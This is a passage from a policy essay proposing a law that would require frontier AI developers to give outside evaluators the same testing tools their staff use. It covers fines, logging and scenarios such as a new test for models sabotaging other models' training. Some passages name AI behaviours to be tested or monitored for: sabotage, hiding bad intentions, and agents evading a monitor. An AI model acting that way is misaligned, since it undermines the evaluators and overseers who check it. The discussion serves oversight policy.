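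> 5. When the developer is preparing to release a model, staff must not use a parallel tool to test it for a risk that official evaluations cover. They may do so for urgent research for up to 30 days, after which the developer must add the tool to the shared interface or stop using it.
> 6. The interface must log every run. The developer must log urgent research in the same way, keep all these logs for five years and open them to the regulator.
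> 7. The developer must publish waiting times, failed runs, repair times and refusals each month, separately for staff and evaluators.
> 8. A developer must not rely on a result it obtained in breach of this clause. The regulator may also fine the developer up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each breach.

The definition of official work has to cover the tests a company uses to make decisions. Otherwise, a company could publish a weak test run through the shared interface and use a better one to decide on the release. Legislators could take most of the definition from the Illinois Act, which already requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, report on risks from internal use every three months, and review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The review before internal use matters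 because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

The definition deliberately counts a reassuring result only if it came through the shared interface, but lets a developer delay a release because of a warning from any tool. If warnings also had to come through that interface, a researcher who found a serious danger with a homemade script just before a launch would have no lawful way to use the result.

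Assigning evaluators goes further than Illinois's approach, which lets the developer pick its auditor. The trial in Gujarat couldn't isolate the effect of random assignment, but an evaluator that the company can't replace has less reason to be lenient. The state's agency will charge large developers their proportional shares of the cost of administering the Act, and a legislature could extend that charge to cover evaluators' fees.

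"Same terms" follows the list that Ofcom used for equivalence of inputs, which includes timing. Illinois law would help with early access because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it under that law. Sharing a checkpoint therefore wouldn't oblige the company to publish a report on an unfinished model.

The security exception discourages false claims of security risk because any restriction also binds the developer's own official testers. The regulator could still approve reasonable differences, such as extra vetting for an evaluator's new employee, whom the developer may not know as well as its own long-serving staff. It should also set a deadline for the vetting, since a developer could otherwise exclude someone by never finishing the background check.

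The regulator needs the logs to spot a shared interface that staff use only for show, but the public needs only a few monthly service measures. It would be sensible to publish these a month late, since they might otherwise reveal that a company is rushing to test something before a launch.

The ban on parallel tools is closer to a deadline for sharing them. Staff can build any tools they want for research on models that aren't headed for release. On models that are, they can try a new test for up to 30 days before they have to share it. The ban covers tests but not extra monitors, because a second monitor may catch an AI agent that the first one misses, and it would make no sense for a law to force a company to switch it off. The company would have to share the second monitor only if it cited it as a safeguard.

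The fines in the Illinois Act would be too small to enforce such a ban. Suppose a company gains $20 million by using a private tool to launch a week earlier, and a regulator has a one in four chance of finding the tool. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter the company. At those odds, the Act's maximum of $3 million would deter only companies with less than $750,000 to gain. A fine of 1% of revenue would be large enough for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which would owe $100 million. Losing the right to rely on the test result may hurt the company even more, because it would have to repeat the test before launching.

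### An experimental tool built last week

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer spends a week building a test for whether a model sabotages other models' training. The researcher runs it on a model due for release in ten days, and the model fails. The test is full of bugs and undocumented, and only the researcher can use it.

The company can postpone the launch at once, and it has 30 days to find out whether the failure is real before it must share the test or abandon it. This seems fair to the researcher, who would otherwise have to explain every bug to outsiders before fixing it. But the company could launch on schedule during those 30 days without disclosing the failure, and evaluators would learn of it only after the model was on sale.

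A sensible amendment would require the company to tell evaluators about any unresolved warning before release, even if the tool wasn't ready to share. The evaluators could then ask to see the transcripts or build a version of the test themselves. This would make some staff more nervous about writing alarming tests, but the company could reduce this by letting them attach a note on how reliable they think the test is.

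If the model passes the new test, the company can't use the result as a reason to launch until the test is on the shared interface, which might take several weeks of engineering. It would instead launch based on its other official tests, if they were enough. The loss is small unless the new test is the only way to examine an important risk, and in that case outsiders should see the test before the company relies on it.

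A developer could avoid the 30-day deadline by renaming its tool every 29 days. To prevent this, the regulator could count all tests of one risk on one model together, starting the 30 days with the first test. Developers would object, with some justification, that two different tests of deception would then share a deadline. The regulator could extend the deadline for a test that was plainly new.

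### A secret training method

A company has found a training method that its competitors don't know about. To judge whether the method might teach a model to hide bad intentions, an evaluator has to know how it rewards the model. The company says it can't risk letting this information out.

Under the clause, a company must show outside evaluators the method if its own official testers rely on it to reach their conclusion, but not if those testers never learn it. The company can require evaluators to read the documents in a locked room. The Illinois Act already allows such conditions for its auditors. The company could also object to an evaluator working for a competitor and ask the regulator to assign another.

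The clause doesn't give evaluators who see the method a right to publish it. Other laws govern publication, and Illinois lets companies redact trade secrets. After METR's experience at Anthropic, legislators would probably want a separate, narrower rule on redactions.

A company could also try to evade the clause by not telling its official testers about the training method. Executives would hear about the method from the engineers who designed it, approve the release partly on that basis, and show evaluators only the limited file that the testers had used. The definition of official work is meant to cover this case by treating the engineers' assessment as official if executives relied on it as a reason to release the model. Proving this reliance would be difficult and would probably depend on minutes, messages and employees willing to talk. Illinois protects employees responsible for addressing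 catastrophic risks when they report violations of its Act, and this protection would also cover reports of violations of a same-tools clause inside the Act.

### A small developer with no tooling team

The clause would exempt most small companies, because it covers only large frontier developers as Illinois defines them. But a company with $30 million in revenue might raise enough from investors to train a very capable model, which could be as dangerous as a large company's.

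A shared interface has fixed costs. If it takes four engineers, at a total of $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million limit but nearly 7% for the small company. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, and a badly designed clause could have that effect.

A small developer could run a free test harness, such as the UK institute's Inspect, on rented computers and give evaluators accounts on the same system, which would be easier than building its own tools. This may cost less than giving outsiders equal access through a separate connection, because a company with no tooling team can't maintain two systems. A small developer is also less likely than a large one to have a private tool. Adapting existing monitoring software to its own systems would take more work, but it has fewer AI agents to monitor.

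Companies that grow past the limit need time to rebuild their testing systems. Illinois gives a developer 90 days after it first becomes large to hire an auditor, which is enough time to sign a contract but too little to rebuild a testing system. A year would be more realistic, with ordinary parity required in the meantime. For small developers of very capable models, the regulator could require only the most important tests on a common harness and skip the monthly figures, which would mean little with one evaluator and a dozen runs.

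### Parity, with reasons for refusal

Legislators could require access parity and make the developer explain every refusal, without regulating how the developer does its own work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend much the same for embedded assessments. A short version would read: "The developer shall give authorised evaluators the access that its staff have for similar work, and shall give written reasons for any refusal within five working days."

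Parity is much less burdensome. Staff can keep their tools and change them whenever they like, nobody has to decide which work is official, and staff avoid the security checks that a shared interface would need. If 40 testers each lost half an hour a day to such checks, the company would lose 20 hours of work daily, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. Parity could also start soon. The European Commission could treat it as part of "adequate" access under the code, and the six companies that signed the accord could include it in the standards they have promised by 31 January.

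Requiring developers to explain refusals works well when they refuse openly, because the evaluator can publish a bad reason. It does little about a developer that agrees and then delivers slowly. For example, an evaluator might ask for the new test harness and be told the account will be ready next month. When the account arrives, half the functions don't work, and the company promises to look into it. The company doesn't have to explain any of this, because it never refused the request.

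Two additions would close part of this gap without restricting the company's internal work. The law could treat a request as refused if the access isn't working within ten working days, which would force the company to give a reason for the delay. It could also require the same monthly service figures as the draft clause, including figures for staff. But if staff have moved to a private tool, their waiting times on the old one may look as bad as the evaluators', and the two groups would wrongly appear to be treated equally. To detect this, the regulator would need records from the tools staff actually use, which would make this lighter rule more intrusive.

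Even with both additions, a parity rule would put less pressure on the developer than the draft clause, under which the developer needs a working interface for its own safety tests. That pressure matters most where delays are easy to excuse and hard to prove deliberate, and least where the developer would have maintained the evaluator's access anyway.

A law could first require parity and impose the stricter duty only on developers that fail to provide it. For example, a developer would have six months to move the affected tests to a shared interface if evaluators waited more than twice as long as staff for two quarters in a row, or if it missed a third of its repair deadlines. Developers could avoid the cost of conversion by treating evaluators well from the start. Britain's phone regulator followed roughly this order, adopting equivalence of inputs after comparable service had failed, but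 the change took years. Writing the trigger into law in advance could avoid most of that delay, provided the regulator could trust the figures used to apply it.
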